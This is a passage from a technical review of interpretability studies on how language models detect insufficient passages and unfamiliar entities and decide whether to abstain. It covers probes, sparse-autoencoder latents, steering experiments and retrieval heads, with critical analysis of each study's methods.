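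Lavi and colleagues therefore tried a simpler method. At each layer and several token positions just before the reply, they took the difference between the average activations for unanswerable and answerable questions. They then kept the direction that most increased the probability of the reply "unanswerable" when added to the activations. On new datasets, it caught only 7.4% fewer unanswerable questions. Much of the remaining loss came from the threshold, since the direction still separated answerable from unanswerable questions but the best threshold differed between datasets. With the threshold reset for each dataset, the direction scored on average only 2.6% below one derived from that dataset.

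Some of the errors came from faults in the datasets. Lavi and colleagues examined 100 mistakes and found that 26 came from wrong labels. In another 12, the answer appeared in the passage but had no clear connection with the question. The same fault may have affected Pandey's tests of whether small models can use a passage.

The direction may reflect the coming reply more than the passage. Lavi and colleagues selected it for its effect on abstention, and their prompts told the model to write "unanswerable" if the passage was insufficient. At the greatest strength they tried, adding the direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. If a direction represented only what the passage contained, the model would need a further step to produce abstention, and this direction might be the result of that step.

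### Sufficiency in single attention heads

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for when a model has read enough. They gave it increasingly long openings of a text, in steps of one tenth, and labelled each sufficient once it included the information needed for the answer. They trained a separate probe on each attention head, then combined classifiers from the five best heads. In Llama-3.2-1B, the best heads were mostly in the middle layers. For comparison, they asked each model whether it had enough information to answer.

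| Model | F1 when asked directly | F1 from attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.6 | 88.3 |
| Mistral 8B | 69.7 | 89.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3 | 87.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1 | 91.1 |

The heads were about equally informative at every model size, but the models' own replies improved greatly with size. Always answering "sufficient" would score about 71, and the one-billion-parameter model did worse than that.

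Length could account for part of the heads' performance. In these datasets, the answer was about equally likely to fall anywhere in the text, so the first tenth was sufficient about 10% of the time and the first nine tenths about 90%. Suppose a rule calls a portion sufficient whenever it covers at least half the text. It would be right in 75% of the cases it flagged and would catch 82% of the sufficient portions, for an F1 of

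2 × 0.75 × 0.82 / (0.75 + 0.82) ≈ 0.78

That is 78 on the table's scale. The heads did better by 9 to 13 points, much less than their margin over the smallest model's own replies. A head could make full use of length only if the texts were similarly long, so the real advantage may be larger.

The signal could also be a by-product of extracting answers from the passage. An attention head that copies an answer will produce different output when there is an answer to copy, so a probe on that head could detect whether the passage is sufficient even if no part of the model evaluates sufficiency. Accurate probes on attention heads are therefore compatible with both the shared and the separate accounts, which differ over whether the result of the head's search for an answer affects abstention.

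### Detecting a fault and reporting it

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) examines the difference between detecting a flaw in a question and reporting it. The experiments used 313 solvable mathematics problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions, which lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. A linear "knowledge probe" learned to predict whether a problem was actually solvable, and a linear "verbalization probe" learned to predict whether the model would treat it as solvable.

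| Model | Knowledge AUROC | Verbalization AUROC | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-4B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Xiros and colleagues conclude that models represent the two properties separately. One problem asked how many licence plates have two letters that are both different and the same. The knowledge probe classified it as unsolvable, but the verbalization probe predicted that Llama-3.1-8B would treat it as solvable, and the model did, answering 1170.

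"Separate" is a little strong. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would have a cosine very close to 0, so even 0.26 indicates some overlap. Some of that overlap is expected, since models declare a problem unsolvable more often when it really is. A cosine below 1 is also weak evidence of a difference, because two probes trained to detect the same property on different problems would not match exactly.

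The effects of prompting are better evidence. When Xiros and colleagues told Qwen3-4B Instruct that it could declare a problem unsolvable, the verbalization probe's verdict changed alone in 24.0% of cases, and the knowledge probe's changed alone in 10.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 18.9% and 17.6%, too close to show a difference. A stronger hint, that the problem was very likely unsolvable, moved Llama's figures further apart, to 35.8% and 13.3%.

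The probes used activations from the model's whole written solution. This gives the verbalization probe an advantage, because by the later tokens the model may already have written that the problem made no sense. In the DeepSeek model, which writes out its reasoning before its answer, the knowledge signal was present from the start and stayed fairly level, while the verbalization signal started lower and grew as the model wrote. This fits a process in which the model detects the flaw first and the decision to report it develops later.

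These problems are more like an arithmetic problem with a missing quantity than a question about an unfamiliar person, but they suggest how a familiarity signal and a sufficiency signal could differ and still affect the same later decision, as in the partly shared account.

### Whether the two signals are one

If a model used one signal for both kinds of ignorance, a probe trained on passage questions should also detect unfamiliar names. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*. They trained a linear probe in a Gemma 2 model to separate answerable from unanswerable passage questions, and it reached about 90% accuracy. The best sparse-autoencoder latent they found for the same questions reached about 80%.

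Heindrich and colleagues then applied the probe and the latents to short texts about actors. In each text, the speaker mentioned seeing an article about the person, praised their acting and asked whether the model knew their age. Some texts named a celebrity, such as Gerard Butler, and others named an unknown person, such as Tania Scott. None of the texts gave an age, so a signal that tracks only whether the passage contains enough information to answer should be the same for both groups, while one that tracks whether the model can answer from any source should differ between them.

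The linear probe and nearly all of the leading latents from the earlier of the two layers did badly on the actors, although other latents in that layer distinguished celebrities from unknown people. In the later layer, a few latents chosen on passages also worked reasonably well on the actors. This pattern favours the partly shared account, in which the signals differ in the earlier layer and overlap somewhat in the later one.

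The evidence is weak, though. Heindrich and colleagues measured accuracy without resetting the threshold for the new questions, and Lavi and colleagues found that a good direction can look poor for that reason alone. The actor questions also differed in wording and form, and Brzezinka's city probes failed after a much smaller change. Heindrich and colleagues tested several latents, so one or two may have worked on both sets of questions by luck.

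The direction from *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* did transfer to some questions without passages. With the threshold reset, it scored 71 to 79 on questions that have no agreed answer, such as philosophical or subjective ones, and 59 to 62 on questions with false premises. Neither set tests familiarity directly. The lower scores are slight evidence against a single signal, because a question about an invented person has a false premise. However, questions with false premises can also be about very familiar things.

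The documents in RepLiQA, one of that paper's datasets, describe things that do not appear on the web, so the model has no parametric knowledge of them whether or not a question is answerable. A direction derived from RepLiQA still detected unanswerable questions about real subjects in the other datasets. The sufficiency signal must therefore depend on something besides whether the model recognises the name. This rules out the simplest version of the shared account, in which name recognition alone serves both purposes, but not a version in which the model searches both its weights and the passage and produces a single result.

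No published study appears to have trained a probe on unfamiliar entities and tested it on insufficient passages, or measured the familiarity signal before and after adding a passage about the entity. The three accounts predict different results for Oskeld, whose birthplace appears in the Lima passage but not in the Copenhagen passage.

| Account | Familiarity probe applied to the passages | Familiarity signal when a passage is present |
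|---|---|---|
| Shared | Separates the Lima passage from the Copenhagen passage | Rises towards Curie's level with the Lima passage only |
| Separate | Does not separate them | Stays low, or rises equally with both passages |
| Partly shared | Separates them only in later layers | Stays low in early layers, then rises with the Lima passage only |

The Copenhagen passage is needed because any passage about Oskeld repeats her name and associates it with maps and Greenland, which might make the name seem more familiar without answering the question. Only a larger rise with the Lima passage than with the Copenhagen passage would show that the signal responds to the missing fact. The two passages should be equally long and mention her equally often, and the question should be worded the same way each time.

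Even successful transfer in later layers could be misleading, because just before the reply, any probe trained to detect ignorance may pick up the model's leaning towards "I don't know". Both kinds of ignorance could produce that leaning through separate mechanisms. Testing models that almost never abstain, such as Bielik, would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a model can lean towards abstaining and still answer.

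### Whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory

When a model does answer, a probe can often detect whether the answer came from the supplied context or from the model's memory. Brink and colleagues built a dataset from Wikipedia passages, AttriWiki, to train such a probe for Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. If a model could name an entity without its passage, they deleted the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it. Otherwise, they left the name in so that the model had to read it. Each text ended with a cue such as "The river is called", and they recorded the model's activations as it completed the sentence.

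At the first token of the answer, Brink and colleagues' linear probe, which combined information from all layers, classified the source with an F1 of 0.91 to 0.92. Classifiers that used only the words of the passage scored 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some of the probe's performance but far from all of it. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024) trained an earlier probe on prompts that contradicted what the model knew, so that probe may have partly detected the contradiction. On such prompts, the earlier probe scored 0.64 to 0.76, while Brink and colleagues' probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 despite being trained without contradictions.

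The probe was also 92–99% accurate on two other datasets, but a probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have been right every time. All the questions in one dataset came with a passage and called for reading, while those in the other had no passage and called for memory. Brink and colleagues therefore paired questions the model could answer from memory with irrelevant passages, and the probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory.

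The probe cannot simply be detecting whether the model knows a fact. This was a possible explanation because every memory example in the probe's training data involved something the model knew, and every reading example involved something it didn't. To test this, Brink and colleagues supplied passages containing answers that the model already knew. The probe attributed 87.1% of these answers to the passage. When the model knew the fact but the passage was irrelevant, the probe attributed 92% of answers to memory.

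When an unrelated passage included the answer string, the probe's score fell to 0.72, and the score of a more flexible non-linear probe fell to 0.54, close to chance. Some of the signal therefore depends on whether the answer appears in the prompt, even if the model didn't take it from there.

The probe's success implies that by the time a model begins to answer, its internal state differs depending on whether it read the answer in the passage or recalled it from its weights. This supports separate searches, which are part of both the separate and the partly shared accounts. It fits less well with a single search that treats the weights and the passage alike, though one search could cover both and record where it found the answer. The results are not direct evidence about abstention, because every example called for an answer.

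A useful test would be to apply the same probe to confabulated answers, such as a birthplace the model invents for Oskeld after the passage about bees. The probe has only two labels, so it would have to attribute the birthplace to either memory or the passage. If it consistently labeled such answers as memory, the model would probably be running its usual recall process without a fact to recall. If it labeled them as coming from the passage, the irrelevant text may have contributed to the invention.

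### Readable signals that may have no effect

Even the near-perfect AUROCs for Bielik do not show that the models use the familiarity signal. Famous names appear often in training text, so a model will process them differently from rare ones even if that difference has no effect on abstention. There were also only two refusals, which left almost no variation in abstention for the signal to explain.

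To test whether Flan-UL2 uses its sufficiency signal, Slobodkin and colleagues altered the last layer so that no linear probe could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. According to Xiros and colleagues, this made the model worse at abstaining, so at least some of the information that probes could read affected the reply. Because the change was in the last layer, it may have removed the model's tendency to abstain without changing its earlier judgement of the passage.

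When Xiros and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B Instruct with their own directions, the model abstained more on unsolvable problems, but at high strengths its abstention on solvable ones also rose, from about 1% to as much as 60–80%. They reduced this unwanted abstention by steering only at tokens where the knowledge probe indicated that the problem was unsolvable. In Llama-3.1-8B and the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, steering moved the activations as intended but had no detectable effect on abstention at any strength.

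Lavi and colleagues, by contrast, could make the closely related Llama-3-8B abstain on almost every question. The two groups used different tasks and chose their directions differently. Xiros and colleagues used directions from probes trained to separate the examples, while Lavi and colleagues searched for one that changed the reply. A direction can separate examples well and still have little influence on what the model writes.

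## Experiments that alter the signal for unfamiliar entities

A familiarity signal as clear as the one in the Bielik models might still have no effect on what a model writes. Researchers can test for an effect by changing the signal and checking whether the model abstains more or less often. Changing the signal does alter how often several other models abstain, but some of the changes to the signal were far larger than any that occur naturally.

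### Latents for known and unknown entities

To find the latents in Gemma 2, Ferrando and colleagues used prompts about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". The base model, which had no training as an assistant, completed each prompt. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. The researchers discarded the cases in between. They then recorded which latents were active at the last token of each name and gave every latent a score for unknown entities:

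s = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

The score for known entities reverses the subtraction. They calculated both scores separately for each of the four entity types and ranked the latents by their lowest score, so a latent that detected only obscure songs would rank low. In the 26-layer, two-billion-parameter model, the best latent for known entities was in layer 13 and the best for unknown entities in layer 15. As a check, they tested the latents on 283 songs released after the model's training data ended. The unknown-entity latents were active more often on these songs, and the known-entity latents less often.

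A single latent is an imperfect detector, though. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same two latents on 800 held-out entities. The known-entity latent had an AUROC of 0.87 and the unknown-entity latent 0.75, so other parts of the activations probably carry much of the model's information about a name.

### Steering the latents

Ferrando and colleagues steered the chat version of the model, which its developers had trained to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown entities while adding the unknown-entity latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's turn. The added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream vector. The model declined nearly every question, whatever the type of entity. It also declined to answer a question about a well-known basketball player under the same steering.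 Steering with the known-entity latent reduced abstention only slightly, though it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers also altered every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction, and the model abstained far less often. This is better evidence than steering that the model uses the direction, because steering only tests the effect of adding more of it. However, removing the direction at every layer and token also disrupts anything else that depends on it.

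Because the latents came from the base model, Ferrando and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attached abstention to a familiarity signal that already existed.

When asked "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown?" and similar questions, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities. Steering with either latent moved the answer in the expected direction, but the known-entity latent had only a slight effect.

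### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention heads that retrieve an entity's attributes in Gemma 2 2B, including one in layer 18 and one in layer 20, attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent reduced their attention even to known names, and steering with the known-entity latent increased it. Unfamiliarity may therefore weaken the model's recall as well as make it more likely to abstain.

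If the same heads also fetched answers from passages, the familiarity signal could affect reading too. This experiment doesn't show that they do, because its prompts contained no passages. Even if they did, the steering changed attention to the name, whereas an answer such as "Lima" would be at another token. A head's attention weights add up to 1, so any attention it withdraws from the name has to go somewhere else. Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to "Oskeld", 20% to "Lima" and 20% to everything else. If steering halves the weight on the name before the head rescales its weights, the share for "Lima" becomes

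0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.2) ≈ 0.29

In this example, making the name less familiar would help the model read the passage. Familiarity and reading may therefore be linked, but the direction of the link is unknown.

### The default "can't answer" state

Ferrando and colleagues' results do not establish how a known name stops a model from abstaining. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced this process in the default "can't answer" circuit of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement for the model's MLP neurons from 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and worked out how these features influenced one another on a given prompt. They then tested their findings by changing groups of features in the original model.

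When someone asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, features that respond to any question to the assistant activate the "can't answer" features. Fragments of Batkin's name activate "unfamiliar name" features, which also activate the "can't answer" features. Other features respond to the topic of sport and make the model more likely to name one, but their effect is too weak, so the reply begins with an apology.

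When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activate "known entity" and "known answer" features, which inhibit the model's default of declining to answer. This default acts as the threshold in the earlier example, setting how much evidence of knowledge the model needs before it answers.

Interventions supported most of this account. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited these features on the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

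The circuit can also misfire. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Some of the known-entity and known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because the model recognised his name, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features even though the model had no correct answer to give. When the researchers inhibited the known-entity and known-answer features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It declined without any intervention when asked the same question about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who contributed to the study. Llama 3.1 8B's confident errors about familiar subjects in Setiawan's tests could have a similar cause.

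Activating the "unfamiliar name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the Jordan question, and most interventions had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also say their method gives satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and the cases they publish are ones where it succeeded.

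The results also differ from those for Gemma 2 2B, where the unknown-entity latent affected abstention strongly and the known-entity latent affected it only slightly. Claude seems to abstain mainly because no familiar entity suppresses its default of abstaining, whereas an active signal of unfamiliarity can make Gemma abstain. But Gemma already answered most of the questions about unknown entities, so the known-entity latent had less room to reduce abstention.

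### Steering beyond the natural range

Che and Li repeated the experiment of steering Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity latent, using 400 new questions. Abstention rose from 33% to 79%, as scored by a judge model. The original study's method of matching set phrases would have given 92% for the steered model, so part of the near-universal abstention that study reported may have come from its scoring.

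They then changed the latent only at the last token of the name and set it to exact values. On questions about unknown entities, the latent's median value was 4.8 and its highest was 31.7, while the published steering raises it to about 118.

| Value of the unknown-entity latent | Abstention on 400 questions |
|---|---|
| Left alone | 37.0% |
| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% |
| 118, as in the published steering | 49.0% |

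The change of 1.5 points within the natural range could be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2. Che and Li warn that very large edits may work through parts of the model that the latent doesn't normally influence. The table doesn't require that explanation, however. The natural target raised the latent by about 11 units and the high one by about 113. If the effect were proportional to the change, the high target's 12 points would predict a rise of

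12 × 11 / 113 ≈ 1.2 points

for the natural target, close to the 1.5 that they observed. The latent may influence abstention in the same way throughout its range but vary too little in practice to matter much.

The 49% is also well below the 79% from the published steering method, although the latent reached the same value at the name. The main difference is that the published method also edits the tokens between the name and the reply. Most of its effect therefore seems to come from editing those later tokens, which may work more by directly promoting abstention than by changing how familiar the name appears.

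Another test used pairs of names for the same entity, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 points. When Che and Li copied the whole residual vector from the common name to the rare one, they recovered 10.6 of those points. When they copied only the value of the known-entity latent, accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The residual vector at that token therefore contains information that helps the model answer, but this latent doesn't carry it.

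### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's main tests move natural values between prompts. Each pair consists of a question about a known entity and a similar question about an unknown one. Installation copies a feature's value from the unknown entity's prompt into the known one's, and removal copies the other way. If A is the abstention rate, the natural contrast is

D = A(unknown) − A(known)

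and the two scores are the shares of this contrast that each edit accounts for:

Installation = [A(known, with unknown's value) − A(known)] / D

Removal = [A(unknown) − A(unknown, with known's value)] / D

Installation would test whether replacing Curie's value with Oskeld's makes the model abstain on Curie, and removal would test whether replacing Oskeld's value with Curie's makes it answer about Oskeld. A score of 1 would mean that installation reproduced the whole difference or that removal eliminated it.

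In a rescue experiment, the experimenter first edits an earlier layer to make an unknown entity look known, which lowers abstention. The experimenter then leaves that edit in place and restores the feature's original value in a later layer. The score is the share of the lost abstention that returns. If the earlier layers affect abstention only through this feature, all of the lost abstention should return.

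Che and Li tested the two Gemma latents and a familiarity direction in each of two models, defined as the difference between the average activations for known and unknown entities. They edited the activations at the last token of the name, at layer 15 for both directions. For comparison, they also tested 147 features that a tiny model, Pythia-70M, uses to match verbs to singular or plural subjects.

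| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Familiarity direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Unknown-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not run |
| Known-entity latent, Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not run |

Llama abstained 44.75 points more often on unknown entities than on known ones. Installation raised its abstention on known entities by about 40 points, while removal lowered its abstention on unknown entities by only about 3. In Gemma, the difference between known and unknown entities was 27.7 points. Installation raised abstention on known entities by about 7 points, and removal lowered it on unknown entities by about 17. None of the four effects for the latents was clearly different from zero.

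Llama may answer only if it both recognises the entity and finds the requested fact, which would explain its scores. An unfamiliar value would then make it abstain on Curie, but a familiar value would not make it answer about Oskeld, because it would still have no birthplace to give. This resembles the separate "known entity" and "known answer" features in Claude. It is also compatible with a search whose result affects abstention, as in the shared account. Gemma's scores fit the opposite arrangement, in which abstention needs several signs of ignorance at once and removing one is often enough to produce an answer.

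Both explanations are uncertain. The edits affected one token in one layer, and later components may have compensated for them, which would make removal and rescue look weaker than they should. When Che and Li tested a direction for declining to answer when instructed to, setting it to zero at one token in one layer lowered refusal by 5 points, but removing it at every layer and token lowered refusal by 45 points. The extent of the edit may also explain why Ferrando and colleagues saw a large effect when they deleted the unknown-entity direction throughout the model, while removing the latent's value at one token had almost no effect.

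### Perfect detection with weak control

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared the direction that best detects fake entities with the one that best makes the model refuse to answer about them. They gave Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 1.000. The names were obviously invented, and classifying them by the size of the name's input vector alone, before any layer had processed it, was 83% accurate. But the model does more than detect odd spellings, because one attention head also separated common real entities from obscure ones with an AUROC of 0.993.

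Using this information to change behaviour was harder. When Galeone and colleagues added the difference between average activations for fake and real entities, the model fabricated more. Amplifying a sparse-autoencoder latent for unrecognised names by up to 50 times didn't change refusals. That latent was in layer 22, much later than the one Ferrando and colleagues had used in the same model, so latents that respond to unfamiliar names can have very different effects.

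They explain the gap by the angle between two directions, one made from words associated with uncertainty and the other from words associated with refusal. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.12, which puts them about 83° apart. To make each direction, they took the vectors the model uses to score possible next tokens and subtracted the average for one list of words from the average for another.

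| Direction | Words it favours | Words it disfavours |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | I, Unfortunately, There, It, This | The, In, Paris, Tokyo, 1 |
| Refusal | No, cannot, doesn't, I | The, Yes, is, It |

The lists overlap. Both directions favour "I" and disfavour "The", which pulls them together, while "It" is on opposite sides and pushes them apart. The overlap alone could produce a cosine of about 0.12. Suppose that every token's vector has one part common to all tokens and another part, of equal length for each token, that is unrelated to any other token's. The common part disappears in the subtraction. What remains gives

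cos = (1/5)(1/4)(1 + 1 − 1) / √(10/25 × 8/16) ≈ 0.11

Replacing "It" with an unrelated word in either list would double the result to 0.22. Real token vectors are less regular than the ones in this example, but the calculation shows how much the figure depends on which words the researchers choose.

Galeone and colleagues found cosines of 0.12 to 0.20 between their detection and refusal directions in four models. The agreement across models does not rule out an artefact of word choice, contrary to their argument, because they used the same kinds of words in each model and any overlap between those words was repeated too. The name "detection direction" is also doubtful, since its words include "Unfortunately", a typical way to begin an abstention. The cosine therefore compares opening words supposedly for detecting ignorance with opening words for declining, more than it compares a familiarity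 signal with abstention. A second detection direction, derived from activations without word lists, avoids this problem, and its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06.

To bridge the gap, they rotated the detection direction 15° towards the refusal direction. If d is the detection direction and r is the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to it, the new direction is

cos(15°) d + sin(15°) r ≈ 0.97d + 0.26r

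Adding the rotated direction raised refusals about obviously invented entities from 40% to 73%, and refusals about more plausible fakes, such as the "Treaty of Valmora", from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only one of 55 questions about real things. This is a useful improvement, but the main test compared the rotated direction only with no steering, so it doesn't show that the rotation helped. In a smaller test on 20 fake entities, the unrotated direction raised refusals from 60% to 85% and the rotated one raised them to 90%, a difference of one entity.

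Galeone and colleagues report that the cosine between the detection and control directions does not predict whether a behaviour is easy to steer, though they had hoped it would. They could easily make the model stop wrapping data in code markers, even though the two directions for that behaviour were also nearly perpendicular when derived independently. Many directions can detect fake entities, so there is no single angle between detection and control. Perpendicular directions can also be connected, because a later layer can read from one and write to the other.

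Galeone and colleagues also describe their models as showing a double dissociation, because Gemma detects fake entities but usually fabricates answers about them, while Llama 3.2 1B refuses to answer questions about any of them despite a cosine of 0.20. But Llama answers questions about real entities, so it must distinguish them from fake ones somehow, as Galeone and colleagues acknowledge. Llama is therefore not an example of a model that abstains selectively without detecting fake entities.

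### Steering by degrees of familiarity

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka showed that a familiarity direction can completely control abstention in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 despite having a low cosine with a refusal direction. The familiarity direction was the average layer-30 activation for famous athletes minus the average for obscure and invented ones. The refusal direction, at layer 44, came from comparing unfamiliar athletes that the model had declined to describe with those it had described. The cosine between the two directions was −0.14.

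Brzezinka then steered the model along the familiarity direction at a range of strengths, with 42 athletes in each group. Pushing towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing towards "familiar" lowered refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent made-up biographies instead. Refusal rates changed gradually and almost perfectly in order of steering strength.

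The added vectors were smaller than in Ferrando and colleagues' experiment. The largest had a length of 24 times the activations' root-mean-square value. Since an activation vector has 3,840 numbers, this is 24/√3840, or about 39%, of the activation vector's length. The added vector that eliminated refusals was about 13%. However, the intervention acted at every token, including those of the reply as the model wrote it. The experiment shows that the direction can control abstention, but Brzezinka notes that it doesn't show that the familiarity the model computes from the question normally does so. Random vectors of the same size produced no refusals, but they are a weak comparison because they reduced the text to nonsense at the highest strengths.

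Steering along the refusal direction had a more limited effect. Pushing against it cut refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36%, while pushing towards it added only 5 to 7 percentage points and left refusals about famous athletes unchanged. Steering can therefore change refusal without making an unfamiliar athlete look familiar.

The study also shows that a signal's weak correlation with behaviour does not rule out a causal effect. Among obscure and invented athletes, the familiarity score barely predicted which ones the model would decline to describe, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Brzezinka had expected the direction to have no effect on those athletes, but steering along it controlled refusal completely.

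Whether a model declines to answer also depends on more than familiarity. In a larger test without steering, Gemma 4 declined 52–64% of questions about real people but 3% of those about real cities. The largest Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 models in the study never declined in 1,600 answers each, although probes of each model separated real from invented entities with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93.

### Uncertain and confident errors

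All of these interventions changed how familiar an entity looked to the model. A model can also recognise an entity but get a fact about it wrong. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether steering can make a model abstain in such cases. They gave 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model answered once with its most likely reply and five more times by random sampling. When all six answers were wrong, they classed the error as confident if the first answer recurred in at least four of the five samples, and as uncertain if it recurred in at most two.

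They steered each model towards "unknown" and measured the increase in abstention, in percentage points:

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 30 | 4 | 3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18 | 2 | 1 |

A random direction that disturbed unrelated text by the same amount increased abstention on uncertain errors by only 7, 9 and 1 points. Steering helped most where the model's answers already varied and did little for errors the model repeated consistently. A single threshold could explain this if uncertain answers lie just above it and confident ones well above it.

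Sadeghi and Becker also studied why a direction that detects a property may be poor at changing it. They compared directions of the form

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference between the average activations of two classes, Σ describes how much examples vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives less weight to directions along which examples of the same class vary widely. That makes it easier to separate the classes, but it also discards part of the difference between them. When λ is very large, w is simply the difference in averages. For truthfulness, the best direction for detection had only 21–64% as much effect as the difference in averages, at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text.

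The gap between the two directions was smaller for "unknown". On uncertain errors, the detection direction raised abstention by 32 points in Llama, compared with 44 for the difference in averages, and the two were nearly equal in Qwen and Gemma. But the label "unknown" covered every question for which none of the six answers was correct, and in 68–92% of those cases the model's main reply was already an abstention. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the direction mostly separates questions the model will decline from ones it will answer correctly. It may therefore be closer to abstention itself than to an earlier signal of ignorance, which could explain why it works fairly well for both detection and steering.

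### Whether detection and abstention are one mechanism

These models use at least partly different mechanisms to detect unfamiliarity and to abstain. A model can detect invented names reliably and never abstain, and Gemma 4 treats people and cities so differently that something besides familiarity must influence whether it abstains. The Claude experiments also found distinct groups of features for recognising an entity and for declining to answer.

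Familiarity and abstention are connected in models that have learned to abstain. Changing the familiarity signal changed abstention in Gemma 2, Gemma 4, Llama 3.1 and Claude. It is less certain how much ordinary abstention depends on this connection, because only a few tests kept to natural values and their results varied. In those tests, installing the signal in Llama had a strong effect, removing it in Gemma 2 had a moderate effect, and changing the published latents had very little effect. Familiarity and other information probably feed into a later decision about whether to answer. This is compatible with the separate account, the partly shared account, and a version of the shared account in which familiarity is only one part of a search through the model's knowledge and the passage.

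### No measurements with passages

None of the experiments measured context use. Each tested recall or abstention without a passage that could supply the answer, so an intervention that made a model confabulate about Oskeld might have impaired, improved or had no effect on its ability to use supplied context.

In an early chat version of Gemma, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones, with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on ordinary text about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. The same latent might therefore respond both to gaps in a text and to gaps in the model's knowledge. But stating that a cause is unknown differs from leaving out a birthplace, and the researchers didn't test whether this latent affects abstention.

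The "can't answer" features in Claude are active whenever the assistant says it has too little information. If a supplied passage with too little information also activated them, they would be a plausible shared stage in how the model uses context and how it admits ignorance.

Galeone and colleagues came closest to the lesion experiment for which the three accounts predict different results. They zeroed the output of all attention heads from layer 17 onwards in Gemma 2 2B, including the two heads that Ferrando and colleagues linked to fetching attributes. Refusals about fake entities rose from 60% to 75%, while correct answers about real ones fell only from 100% to 95%, so the model was no worse at telling the two apart. If the same lesion also stopped the model from using supplied passages, that would be evidence against the shared account. However, nobody gave the lesioned model a passage,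 and judging by the percentages, the experiment probably used only about 20 questions of each kind.

Che and Li's installation test could settle more if researchers recorded the familiarity signal while the model answered the question about Oskeld without a passage, then copied it into a run that included the Lima passage. If the signal reflects only her name, it should already be similar in both runs, and the model should still answer "Lima". If it reflects the result of a search through both the weights and the passage, copying it should make the model abstain even though the passage contains the answer. On the partly shared account, copying should cause abstention only in the later layers, after the model has combined the information about the name and the passage.

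## Experiments that alter how models read context

Researchers have disabled the parts of many models that read passages, but they usually record only whether the model still answers correctly. A made-up answer and an admission of ignorance both count as failures. These experiments therefore provide much more evidence about how reading differs from recall than about how either affects whether a model admits ignorance.

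### How a head copies an answer

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified retrieval heads by hiding a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asking a question that only the needle answers. At each step of the reply, a head counts as copying if the token that it attends to most is in the needle and is also the token that the model is writing. If k is the set of tokens in the needle and g is the set of tokens the head copies, then

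retrieval score = |g ∩ k| / |k|

Wu and colleagues scored each attention head by the fraction of the needle's tokens it copied, so a head that copied nine of ten tokens scored 0.9. They averaged each head's scores over about 600 tests per model and set the threshold for a retrieval head at 0.1. Only about 3–6% of heads met this threshold.

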